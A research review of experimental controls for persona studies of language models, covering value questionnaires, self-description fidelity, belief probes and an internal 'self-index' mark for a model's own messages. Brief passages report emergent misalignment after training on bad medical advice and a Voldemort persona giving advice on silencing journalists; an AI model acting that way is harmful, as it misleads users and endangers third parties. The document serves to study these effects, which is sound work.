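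Controls that match the prompt's length or add a favourite colour have the same limitation, because removing the character's traits also removes the words that describe them. The librarian experiment comes closest to showing adoption, because Opus spoke in the first person about a job it had no instruction to protect. But the experiment never presented Linnea's biography as a description of someone else.

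## Unrelated prose, encyclopedia text and scattered facts as controls

A paragraph about ocean currents describes no speaker, unlike a paraphrase of "helpful assistant" or a librarian's biography. The size of any shift in behaviour it causes therefore suggests how much of the reckless trader persona's effect could come from general disturbance.

### Value questionnaires after music, code and small talk

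Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They gave it two questionnaires that psychologists give to people. One scores ten personal values, such as benevolence, power and tradition, and the other six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and indulgence.

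The context varied in three ways, none of which has much to do with how highly someone values tradition. In the first, each question came at the end of a short chat with a simulated user about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. In the second, the question appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, Python, C++ or LaTeX. In the third, it followed the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

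For each context, they asked every question separately, took the model's most likely answer, and repeated the questionnaire 50 times with the answer options in a different order. They then tested whether average scores differed between contexts by more than the reordering would explain. Chat topics and text formats significantly changed all 16 scores. The music paragraphs changed 13, all except power, power distance and masculinity. Some changes make a kind of sense, such as a higher indulgence score after a chat about jokes than after one about grammar, but others don't, such as lower benevolence, universalism and self-direction when the questions were asked in C++ instead of chat.

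A statistically significant difference can still be small, particularly with 50 runs per context, so Kovač and colleagues compared ChatGPT's changes with those psychologists have measured in people. ChatGPT's were often much bigger than the changes over eight years of early adulthood. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, because people filling in a questionnaire remember their earlier answers and may want to be consistent with them, while ChatGPT received each question separately.

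Deliberately assigned personas changed scores on the same questionnaires. On a scale from 0 to 1, when GPT-3.5 was told that it was a person who cared far more about certain personal values, those values scored an average of 0.68 higher than the others. The difference was 0.56 when the prompt instead introduced "answers from" such a person. On a personality questionnaire, the order was reversed for a later version of GPT-3.5, with 0.33 for "you are" and 0.40 for the third-person wording. Neither wording was consistently better across the 16 models tested. Under both wordings, the model had to give the person's answers, so comparing them doesn't show whether it adopted the character or predicted what the character would say.

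Kovač and colleagues call the unplanned changes "unexpected perspective shifts", and they use "perspective" more broadly than "character". Program code has a perspective in their sense, even if thousands of people wrote it. They also hold that a model can't be used without inducing some perspective. If that is right, no text is neutral, and the ocean-currents paragraph brings a perspective too. But the experiment doesn't show that these changes are shifts in perspective. To show that, the researchers would have needed to predict the direction of the changes, for example from the values of people who write C++, but they describe the changes as hard to predict. General disturbance would explain unpredictable changes equally well.

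The study's more useful result for persona research is that different unrelated texts, such as a paragraph on gospel and one on jazz, gave different value scores. An experimenter who uses a single paragraph as the control may therefore mistake a quirk of that paragraph for the effect of unrelated text in general. The study itself used only one paragraph per genre, so it can't distinguish an effect of gospel from an effect of the particular paragraph about it. Several control texts in more than one style would give a better estimate of the general effect.

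### A measure of how far a text moves a model

*The Quine Test* used several such texts. It mainly tested whether a model can write a description of itself that makes another model choose as it does. Ten models from nine labs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote a first-person description of their values, preferences and ways of deciding. The researchers then used each description as the system prompt for another model or for a fresh copy of the same model. Used this way, the description is a persona prompt, so the experiment also compares a persona with unrelated prose.

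The models answered 110 questions with two options each. One question offers a choice between "a memorable rounded figure for the headline" and the exact, awkward figure with its decimals. Others concern ethics, culture, AI governance and the model itself. The researchers started with 200 questions and rejected 90 because too many models changed their answer when the two options were swapped. They also screened models for this problem. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer with the order on 78% of the trial questions, and a model like that has no stable preference for a persona to change.

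Each model answered every question four times, twice in each order, which gives an estimated probability of choosing the first option. The researchers compare two sets of probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For a question on which one model has probability p and the other q,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy of a two-way choice in bits, which is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 when it is even. The divergence is 0 if the models choose alike and 1 if they always choose opposite options. If one always picks the first option and the other picks it half the time, it is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. Fidelity is one minus the average divergence over all the questions:

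F = 1 − mean JSD

The usable part of the fidelity scale is narrow, and scores aren't percentages of matching answers. A model compared with a second run of itself scored 0.979 on average, because its answers vary a little by chance. Two different models, both given the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", scored about 0.89.

Three fidelities make up the analysis, all of them measured against the author's ordinary choices:

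- B, the baseline, is the fidelity of another model that has read nothing about the author.
- F_cross is the fidelity of that other model after reading the author's self-description.
- F_self is the fidelity of a fresh copy of the author after reading the same text.

The gain from the description is F_cross − B, the reader's score with the description minus the baseline. In the paper's worked example, DeepSeek-V3 writes the description and GLM-4.5-Air reads it. The baseline for this pair was 0.886. With DeepSeek's 500-word description as its system prompt, GLM scored 0.831, so the description reduced its similarity to DeepSeek by 0.055 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.099). A fresh copy of DeepSeek reading the same text scored 0.929.

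In that last figure, DeepSeek stayed closer than GLM only because it started closer, not because it recognised itself in the description and made better use of it. A copy of DeepSeek that had read nothing scored 0.985, and the description moved DeepSeek and GLM away from their own usual choices by about the same amount.

Across the 20 pairs of author and reader, the average gain from a 500-word description was −0.018. Ten pairs had a significant loss and one had a significant gain. Longer descriptions were no better, nor were descriptions written by models that knew the text would have to drive another system.

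### Self-descriptions against ocean currents

Reading its own description also moved each model away from its ordinary choices. The averages over the ten models were:

| System prompt | Fidelity to the model's ordinary choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant prompt, second run | 0.979 |
| None | 0.960 |
| 529 words on ocean currents | 0.954 |
| 537 words on everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description, about 500 words | 0.926 |
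| The model's own self-description, about 500 words | 0.918 |

The model's own description lowered the score by 0.061, about the same as completely reversing seven of the 110 choices. Prose about everyday scenes lowered it by 0.036, and prose about ocean currents by 0.025. So between about two fifths and three fifths of that drop also occurred with text that had no speaker or opinions and was unrelated to the questions.

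Even the smaller loss may come mostly from removing the assistant prompt, not from reading about ocean currents. Each text replaced that prompt instead of following it, and removing the prompt without replacing it already produced a loss of 0.019. Putting the ocean-currents text in its place increased the loss by only 0.006. A persona prompt often replaces a default prompt in the same way, so some of its apparent effect may come from no longer telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. An experimenter can check this by keeping the default prompt and adding the persona after it.

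The extra movement under a model's own description, beyond what unrelated prose produces, is fairly fragile. Compared with factual prose like the ocean-currents text, it was significant at 500 and 2,000 words, and nine of the ten models showed it. It was borderline compared with the descriptive scenes, and absent at 100 words. Grok 4.3 also contributes a lot to the average, since it fell to 0.843 under its own description but stayed at 0.968 with ocean currents. Without Grok, the average gap between self-description and ocean currents shrinks from 0.036 to 0.026, and the gap for everyday scenes from 0.025 to 0.015. Kimi K2.5 moved less under its own description than under the everyday scenes.

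Another model's description had nearly the same effect as the model's own, so the cause of the extra movement isn't specific to reading about oneself. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may not come from identity at all. The self-descriptions are in the first person, give directions about how to decide, and sometimes include instructions to refuse, while the unrelated prose does none of these things. Gemma 4 31B's description of itself included an instruction to say that it had no preferences, and with one such description as its system prompt, the model gave a usable answer to only 163 of 440 requests. A first-person text that gives directions about something unrelated, such as how to prune roses, would have been a closer control.

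Unrelated prose can produce what looks like partial adoption. The researchers measured, question by question, how far readers moved towards the author. Readers given a self-description moved by 0.18 of the gap between the two models, and readers given unrelated prose moved by 0.11, although the prose contained no information about any author. A likely reason, which the researchers suggest but didn't test, is that any disturbance makes extreme choices less extreme. If a reader picks an option 95% of the time and the author picks it 60% of the time, anything that makes the reader less decisive brings it closer to the author on that question. An experimenter who checked only for movement towards the character would have credited most of this movement to the description.

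The descriptions contained a little information about who wrote them. A reader's choices were closer to an author's after it read that author's description than after it read a third model's, but only by 0.006. When the researchers tested which of two models a reader had moved further towards, the reader had moved further towards the true author in 46 of 96 cases, and guessing would have given 48. Within one reader, the changes produced by different authors' descriptions correlated with each other at 0.53 and with the changes produced by unrelated prose at 0.29. So readers seem to respond to AI self-descriptions as a kind of text, largely regardless of which model wrote them.

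### The adoption instruction and the positive controls

The readers may have treated the descriptions only as background. To test this, the researchers added a sentence telling the reader that the text described who it was and that it should answer exactly as that entity would. The instruction didn't help. On the six pairs tested with it, the average gain was −0.013, compared with −0.004 on the same pairs without it. The models that wrote the descriptions also didn't get any closer to their own ordinary choices when they received the instruction.

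A null result like this may only mean that system prompts are too weak to change these choices, or that the measure is too coarse to register a match. A positive control tests for these problems with a text that should produce a match. In this control, readers received an answer key listing the author's choices on all 110 questions. Fidelity rose to between 0.955 and 0.960 in three separate groups of models, close to the 0.979 that a model achieves against itself. The author did no better with the key than the other models in its group.

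The answer key shows that a prompt can change the choices and that the measure detects the change. But copying answers from a list is much easier than working out what a described character would prefer, and readers might have been able to do only the first. So the researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words, each describing an outlook in the second person. One outlook was cautious and deferential to human oversight, one was based on autonomy and discovery, and one was concerned only with total welfare. The choices a model made under a policy became the target. Other models moved towards that target by 0.198 when they read the policy, and by 0.185 when they read a description the first model had written of itself while under the policy. For the ordinary self-descriptions, with the same readers and questions, the figure was −0.010.

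This shows that readers can use a page of prose about an outlook to make the right choices on questions the page doesn't mention, so a general inability to use such prose doesn't explain the null result with the ordinary descriptions. It still isn't clear why those descriptions failed. The models writing under a policy had an explicit statement of their preferences, which they could partly repeat. The readers also started much further from the policy targets (about 0.68, against 0.86 for the ordinary targets), which left more room for a gain.

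Each policy ends by instructing the model to choose the option that fits the outlook, so the control also doesn't show that the readers adopted anything. They may only have followed the instruction. The null result doesn't show that readers failed to adopt the ordinary descriptions either, because if a model describes itself inaccurately, a reader that fully adopts the described character will still choose differently from the author. The experiment tests whether the text reproduces its author's behaviour, but a persona study usually has no author to compare with.

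The full set of conditions makes it hard to blame the wording, the length or the source of the descriptions:

| Text given to the reader | Average gain | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, 100 words | −0.014 | 20 |
| Self-description, 500 words | −0.018 | 20 |
| Self-description, 2,000 words | −0.013 | 20 |
| Written to drive another system, 500 words | −0.017 | 20 |
| Unrelated prose, 500 words | −0.010 | 20 |
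| Self-description, reworded by another model | −0.007 | 6 |
| Self-description with the adoption instruction | −0.013 | 6 |
| Self-description in the user's message | −0.005 | 6 |
| Best version after five rounds of rewriting | −0.033 | 6 |
| Author's description of its own recorded choices | −0.116 | 6 |
| Another model's description of those choices | −0.124 | 6 |
| Answer key | +0.097 | 6 |

A model that could see which questions the reader had got wrong did the rewriting, and in five of the six pairs none of its versions beat the original. The losses in the two rows about recorded choices are large partly because those choices came from the 90 rejected questions, on which many of the models had no stable preference. With stable questions, the loss for the author's own version shrank to 0.031.

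The paper also shows how the layout of examples can distort results. The researchers gave readers 30 to 90 of the author's choices on other questions, in the form "Given X vs Y, you chose X", and readers moved away from the author by 0.06 to 0.09. Every line listed the chosen option first. Readers picked up this pattern and chose the first option 62.7% of the time after 30 examples, up from 49.5%. When the researchers randomised the order and used examples from stable questions, the average change was −0.008, which can't be distinguished from zero. The layout had contributed to an apparent failure to learn someone's preferences. A similar accident could as easily produce an apparent success, for instance if every example in a reckless trader prompt listed the coin flip first.

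### Facts about one person, many people and no one

Examples can also suggest a character without naming one. In one experiment in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the context contained 32 questions with first-person answers, each giving a fact from the life of a historical figure such as Darwin. The prompt did not identify the person or ask the model to be that person. Llama 3.3 70B took on the figure's identity in 50.4% of its answers to questions about details such as its name and birthplace when given all 32 facts, but almost never when given four. It took on the identities of famous people much more often than those of obscure ones.

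To test whether this changed what the model internally treats as true, the researchers used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it on the activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, so that it gives a high score when the activations look like those for a true statement. They then applied it to new statements, with and without the persona in the context. They acknowledge that the probe may partly track how plausible or familiar a statement is.

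The key comparison is between two kinds of falsehood. Darwin would have believed that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which is false. Other false statements on similar topics are ones that he would have rejected. The researchers collected 120 of each kind for every figure and calculated a protection gap:

protection gap = change in score for falsehoods the figure believed − change in score for falsehoods the figure rejected

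The second term, the change in score for the rejected falsehoods, is the matched control. At Layer 30 of Llama's network, the 32 facts lowered the score of the believed falsehoods by 0.50 and that of the rejected ones by 1.38, a gap of +0.88. "Protection" therefore means only that the score fell less, and the model didn't come to represent the aether as real. Scores for simple, timeless truths fell by 3.26, which shows how much the extra context disturbs the probe's readings in general. A raw change in score would therefore be weak evidence about the Darwin persona.

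A positive gap could still arise from the presence of any facts in the context, so the researchers replaced the biographical facts with three other sets of questions and answers. One used text word for word from Wikipedia. Another used similar material written by a GPT model, such as facts about Antarctica. The third kept the biographical style but mixed facts from the other 14 figures, so no single person fitted them all.

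| Facts in the context | Gap, Llama 3.3 70B | Gap, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| About the right figure | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Shuffled, from the other figures | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Wikipedia, word for word | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia style, written by GPT | +0.33 | −2.24 |

In the main text, the researchers write that the neutral and shuffled facts "do not reproduce the effect". This is true for Qwen but misleading for Llama, where the shuffled facts produced about three quarters of the gap and general knowledge about two fifths. The researchers give these figures in an appendix, where they accept that biographical facts alone are enough to trigger some of the effect. On Llama, the difference between the right person's facts and the shuffled ones is 0.21, which is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but a quarter of the headline figure.

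The matched gap of +0.88 on Llama comes from Layer 30, and the control results beside it presumably do too. But the researchers trained the probe on plain text and applied it to chats, and they report that on Llama it doesn't separate true from false statements in chat format at Layers 24 to 30. It is therefore doubtful that a gap at Layer 30 concerns truth, although after fine-tuning on a figure, the scores at that layer did help predict which of the figure's false beliefs the model would defend. The probe works well at Layer 56, but the matched gap there is only +0.46, and the paper gives no control results for that layer.

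Qwen's results don't have this problem, because its probe separates true from false statements in chat format almost perfectly at the layer used. Only the right person's facts gave a positive average there, and 13 of the 15 figures showed it. This is the best evidence in the study for an effect that depends on the particular person, but it is noisy. The two encyclopedia controls, which ought to be interchangeable, differ by 2.08, which is more than the effect of the right person's facts. The contrast is 1.34 after subtracting one control and 3.42 after subtracting the other. As with the music paragraphs, the size of the persona effect depends on which irrelevant text the experimenter chose.

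Even the comparison with shuffled facts doesn't isolate the effect of the persona. Half of the test statements for Darwin concern his fields, such as geology and fossils, and so do many of the facts about his life. Shuffled facts from Marie Curie, Machiavelli and an Athenian chronicler overlap with those statements much less. Darwin's facts may therefore have their effect through their subject matter, without the model adopting his point of view. The shuffled facts are still in the first person and mostly about the past, so the +0.67 on Llama could come from the model adopting a vague historical persona or just from historical vocabulary. Rewriting Darwin's facts in the third person, or replacing them with facts about Victorian geology, would help separate these possibilities.

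### How deep the different methods go

The same study compared biographical facts with three stronger ways of getting the model to adopt the personas of the historical figures. The first was a system prompt giving the figure's identity, period, style of speech and limits of knowledge. The second added fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The third, Open Character Training, starts from a short constitution for the character. It trains the model to prefer answers that follow the constitution over its own usual answers, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

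All four gave positive protection gaps at Layer 56 on Llama: +0.46 for the 32 facts, +0.56 for character training, +0.86 for the system prompt and +0.93 for fine-tuning. These gaps aren't a good measure of depth, because they put character training below both the system prompt and fine-tuning, even though character training affected behaviour much more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning did.

To test behaviour, the researchers presented one of the figure's false beliefs as the model's own statement, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama defended the belief 14.2% of the time and reasoned from it 34.5% of the time. After character training, these rates were 62.3% and 70.1%.

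Both results have a matched control: falsehoods on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. The fine-tuned models defended those 0.5% of the time and the character-trained ones 13.5%, so neither method simply made the model stubborn. Modesty may explain part of the low rate for fine-tuning, since the Darwin prompt describes him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, and such a person may well give way when told that experts disagree. It can't explain all of it, because the fine-tuned models defended true beliefs from the figure's period 64.9% of the time.

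The probe results support the same conclusion with less certainty. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning raised the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. Character training produced a protection gap of 0.201 on this scale when measured with a probe retrained on the new model, and about 0.04 with the original probe. Further checks suggested that the original probe's calibration caused most of this discrepancy and that topic alone didn't explain the gap. The character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did, which is hard to explain as an artefact of the probe.

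For comparison, training models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods such as Holocaust denial by 0.28. After this training, Llama defended its false claims 56% of the time. But the trained models also defended false statements about harmless facts, so the 56% partly measures a general tendency not to back down.

### Claiming a name and answering as its owner

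Identity questions are the easiest test of a persona for a model to pass. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues scored models separately on how firmly they claimed to be a character and on how far their answers drifted towards harm. They gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona in four ways, and all four versions gave his name when asked who they were. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with 32 in-context examples refused to help. The version made with a two-sentence system prompt gave advice in Voldemort's voice, and the two fine-tuned versions gave advice in a plainer style. We can therefore predict little about a model's behaviour from its claim to be Voldemort.

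The gap between the two scores needs careful interpretation because five of the six parts of the drift score measure refusals and alignment. A model playing Marie Curie took on her identity deeply but scored close to zero on drift, since answering as Curie would isn't harmful. Most configurations had only eight samples per question, and results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. For example, one model playing Voldemort justified its claims in character at a rate of 0.94 with a leading question but 0.55 with an open one.

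Berczi and colleagues also found no configuration with a large drift and a weak claim to the identity, but every configuration they tested, apart from unmodified models, involved a persona. Their finding therefore doesn't establish that behaviour changes only once a model has adopted a character. They didn't test the kinds of persona-free text, such as a paragraph about jazz or a question written in C++, that changed ChatGPT's professed values.

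## The same text as the model's own words or as someone else's

Replacing a persona with unrelated prose removes both the character and the character's words. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to keep the words and change only whether they are presented as the model's own or as someone else's.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A trader who says "I love big swings" uses the words to describe himself, while a colleague who quotes him only mentions them and reveals nothing about her own taste for risk. A quoted-text control applies this distinction to a language model by including the persona's sentences in the prompt but attributing them to someone else. Of the controls that stop presenting the persona's views as the model's own, it keeps the most persona text.

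Pronouns help identify the speaker of a text. *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* (2025) explains grammatical person as a position relative to the speaker (the user), the addressee (the model) and any third party. "I" normally means the user in a user message and the model in an assistant message. An experimenter can therefore change who "I" refers to in "I love big swings" by moving the sentence, unchanged, between a user message and an assistant message.

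### One passage with four owners

Suppose the passage is "I am a reckless trader. I love big swings. I hate leaving money idle." Only the line before it changes:

| Owner | Line before the passage |
|---|---|
| The model | This passage is about you, and the words are yours. |
| The user | This passage is about me, and the words are mine. |
| A third person | This passage is about Smith, and the words are his. |
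| Unstated | File this passage under a suitable heading. |

The model then chooses for itself between the certain £50 and the coin flip. Each pair of versions isolates something different, and none of them changes only one thing:

| Pair | What it isolates | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model and Smith | Whether the description applies to the model | An implied request to act in character; a name |
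| Model and user | Which party to the conversation the description fits | The same request; a hint about what the user would like |
| User and Smith | Whether the model adapts to the person it is helping | A name; how relevant the passage seems |
| Smith and filing | Whether the passage has a stated owner | An extra task, and the heading that the model writes |
| Model and filing | Being described, as opposed to handling a text | The implied request; the extra task |
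| User and filing | Knowing the user's tastes, as opposed to handling a text | The hint about the user; the extra task |

The comparison between the model and Smith is the most useful for testing adoption. Its main weakness is that "the words are yours" amounts to a request to behave like a reckless trader, so instruction-following could also explain a difference. The user's version is a flawed control because a model may pick what it expects a risk-loving user to want. Ren and colleagues got large shifts by describing only the user. The filing version has the opposite problem, because a model that has just sorted a text may give it little weight when answering the next question.

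A quotation also fails as a control if the model doesn't recognise it as a quotation. *Mind the Quote* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two small models could answer multiple-choice questions about a passage from earlier in a conversation. Putting markers around the passage raised accuracy from 28.4% to 34.0% in Qwen2.5 3B and from 21.2% to 30.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the passage just before the question raised it to 83.2% and 78.2% respectively. Larger, newer models may do much better, and finding a passage is a different task from working out who is speaking. Still, it would be sensible to ask the model afterwards whose words the passage was, and to keep the passage the same distance from the question in every version.

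### An internal mark for the model's own messages

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test so far of changing a text's owner. The study put each of 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page with three entries, into an assistant, user or system message without changing a word. It tested 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. In the main test, the text opened the conversation and a user's message followed it.

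They describe the model's internal state with this equation:

h_ℓ,i^(r) ≈ c_ℓ,i + 1[r = A] u_ℓ,i + ε_ℓ,i^(r)

Here h is the state at layer ℓ and token i when the text has role r. The term c covers the content and the ongoing computation. The bracket equals 1 if the role is assistant (A) and 0 otherwise, so the model adds the offset u only to its own messages. Li and colleagues call this offset the self-index. The last term, ε, is everything else.

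If the mark exists, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together inside the network, and the assistant version should lie further away. Writing D for the distance between two versions, the test is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS)/2)

If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each, R_A is 0.25. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. A layer has the mark if R_A is the lowest of the three in at least 80% of 75 held-out texts. A model has the mark if any layer after the first third of the network has it. Of the 25 models, 13 had the mark.

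The test ranks distances, so a model can pass it even if the mark is small. Next-token predictions give a better idea of the mark's size. Li and colleagues compared the effect of moving a text from a user message to an assistant message with the effect of changing one ordinary word before it, such as "hospital's record" to "school's record". In the models that could also recognise their own messages, the effect of the word change was a median of 8% of the effect of the move. In the models with neither the mark nor recognition, it was 81%, so changing the text's owner mattered little more than a small rewording.

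To test recognition, they asked who had written the message and offered "you", the user and the system as answers. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others. Seven models passed, and all of them had the mark. The other six models with the mark failed, as did all twelve without it. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the 13 marked models would be 0.004.

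The models counted as recognising their own messages did so to very different degrees. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for 17% of its own and at most 5% of the others. Moonlight-16B-A3B came close to the 10-point margin but has no mark by the 80% rule. It gave "you" an average probability of 0.66 for its own messages and at most 0.59 for the others, and its own messages scored higher for 136 of the 150 texts. A model without the mark may therefore still be slightly sensitive to who wrote a message.

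### Formatting that comes with the role

Chat templates, which turn a conversation into the token sequence that a model reads, often add more to an assistant message than the word "assistant". All seven models that recognised their own messages in the main test have such templates. Qwen3.8-27B's template, for example, puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues removed the block and ran the model without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark remained at only 9 of the 64 layers.

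That is a large effect for formatting with no content, but formatting can't be the full explanation. With reasoning switched on and the block removed, Qwen3.8-27B still claimed 63% of its own messages. In the two gpt-oss models, hiding the added tokens from later processing weakened the claims without removing them. Gemma-4-31B's template adds nothing, and the model showed no mark when the text opened the conversation. But when the text answered a user's request, the mark appeared where the model begins its reply, and the model recognised its own messages.

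The Gemma result also suggests that the main test was slightly unnatural, since conversations rarely open with the assistant. Li and colleagues tried the more natural order in 17 models. Again, none recognised its own messages without a mark, but some models changed groups. Experimenters who move a persona passage between messages should therefore check exactly which tokens the template adds and use a message order that is normal for the model.

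### Removing and installing the mark

Li and colleagues edited the mark in six models to find out whether recognition depends on it, testing one of the models both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They replaced the model's values along those directions and left the rest of its state unchanged. "Removal" gives the model's own message the values of the user version, and "installation" gives a user's message the values of the assistant version. As a control, they made the same replacement along eight random directions per layer.

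The table shows how often each model answered "you" before the edits, and how much of the gap between the two kinds of message each edit closed. At 100%, the model answers "you" to the edited message as often as it does to the other version.

| Model | "You" for own / user's message | Removal | Installation | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
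| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removal worked in every model. The models still did arithmetic and reported the last number in the text correctly at least 93% of the time, so the edits hadn't just damaged them. Installation was less reliable and barely worked in GLM-5.3-Flash. The random directions did almost nothing in the Qwen and gpt-oss models, so they are a convincing control there. They are less convincing for MiMo and EXAONE, whose claims were weak to begin with. Removing 64 random directions per layer closed 68% of the gap in MiMo and 55% in EXAONE, so almost any large disturbance removes a fair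 amount of their claim.

### A game that depends on who wrote a message

A model may answer "you" when asked who wrote a message without acting on that answer. Li and colleagues therefore had the models play a number-guessing game in which nobody asks who wrote anything. One player, the setter, picks a secret number, and the other guesses. The writer of one message claims the role of setter, in words such as "I'll be the setter. I've picked my number." The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message is its own and guess if it is the user's.

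This is close to a small persona experiment, because the text is a first-person description and the model has to behave differently depending on whether the description applies to it. In eight trial games without edits, the Qwen and gpt-oss models and GLM-5.3-Flash always acted as the setter when the message was their own and never when it was the user's. If we treat "setter" as the persona, the adoption contrast is 100 percentage points.

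The figure makes the comparison look somewhat stronger than it is, because the model becomes the guesser when the user claims to be the setter, so the control assigns the opposite role instead of no role. The system prompt also tells each player what to reply, and a setter has no traits or views. The game shows that these models can work out who "I" refers to and act accordingly, which a model would need to do to adopt a persona stated in the first person.

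MiMo and EXAONE failed the same trial. They acted as the setter in every game when the message was their own, but also in 88% to 100% of games when it was the user's. They seem to have picked up "I'm the setter" regardless of who wrote it. An experimenter who tested only the model's own message would have wrongly concluded that they had adopted the role, which is the mistake a quoted-text control is meant to catch. Eight games is a very small sample, though.

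Li and colleagues decided in advance to edit only the games that passed the trial, which left nine combinations of model, reasoning mode and system prompt. With gpt-oss-120b, removal cut the share of games in which the model acted as the setter by 100 percentage points. With gpt-oss-20b, removal cut it by 53 and 36 points under the two system prompts, and installation raised it by 56 and 72. No edit changed the share the wrong way, and random directions changed it by at most 2 points. But 5 of the 18 edits had no effect, including both removals in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning. The researchers never edited the role label itself, so a model could perhaps still infer its role from the label. The mark contributes to the choice of role, but it is probably not the only influence.

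### From neutral texts to personas

None of the 150 texts describes a persona. Li and colleagues deliberately left out instructions, role names, and the first and second person. A message counted as a model's "own" only because the chat format assigned it to the assistant. That is reasonable for a study of conversation records, but the models hadn't written the texts.

Another difference between the self-index and an ordinary persona prompt is that the index concerns who wrote a text, while the prompt, if it works by adoption, depends on whom the text is about. "You are a reckless trader" normally sits in a system or user message. The study counts both as external, so the words are treated as someone else's even though they describe the model. Where a description sits may matter little in itself, since self-descriptions in *The Quine Test* had about the same effect in the user's message as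 in the system prompt.

For the 12 models without the mark, it is safer to require stronger evidence of adoption than usual. If a model barely distinguishes its own messages from a user's, the simplest guess is that a trader's first-person statement will affect it in much the same way from either source. The statement's content would then explain the effect without assuming that the model treats the statement as its own. Such a model might still adopt a persona, because it might distinguish "you are a reckless trader" from "Smith is a reckless trader" by reading the words. Having the mark doesn't show that a model will adopt a persona either, since six of the 13 marked models couldn't use it to identify their own messages.

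A model's general ability doesn't help predict which group it falls into. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had almost no relation to the mark or to recognition. Qwen3.8-27B has the mark, while two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture don't. Li and colleagues conjecture that training models as agents creates the mark. Qwen's template also changed between those versions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

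### Second-person and third-person descriptions

More experiments have varied the grammatical person of a description, though usually along with something else. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the four versions of the trader passage. It put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey on religion, work, trust and similar matters, to four models, covering 13 combinations of language and country. Three versions of the prompt named the country: "I am from [country]", "Answer as if you are from [country]" and "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" A fourth had no country cue and used only the local language.

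The table gives the average distance between each answer and the model's answer in English with no cue, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Language only | User's country | Model's assigned country | Someone else's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | 0.216 | 0.255 |

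All four models changed their answers more when told to answer as if they came from a country than when told that the user came from there, as we would expect if they adopted the persona. But changing only the language produced more than half of the shift seen under the persona, and stating the user's country produced about half of the rest. Subtracting these shifts leaves between 0.027 and 0.048 that is specific to the persona, much less than the raw shift of about 0.2. The subtraction is only rough, because the shifts are average distances and have no direction.

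Asking about someone else moved the answers most. That third-person prompt asks for a prediction, so the result doesn't show that a third-person description influences the model's own choices more than a persona does. A quoted-text control would instead mention a person from Egypt and then ask for the model's own view. The result does bear on whether a persona answer is just a prediction reported in the first person, because in that case the two prompts should give roughly the same answers. GPT-5.4's predictions were also closer to real survey responses than its persona answers were, with an improvement over the unprompted answers of 0.073 compared with 0.031. For Claude, the improvement was 0.019 for both.

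Every prompt ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to "your view" if unsure, which may have widened the gap. That instruction doesn't suit a request to predict another person's answer, and in the persona version "your view" could mean the model's or the character's. The persona prompt may therefore have produced a mixture of the two views.

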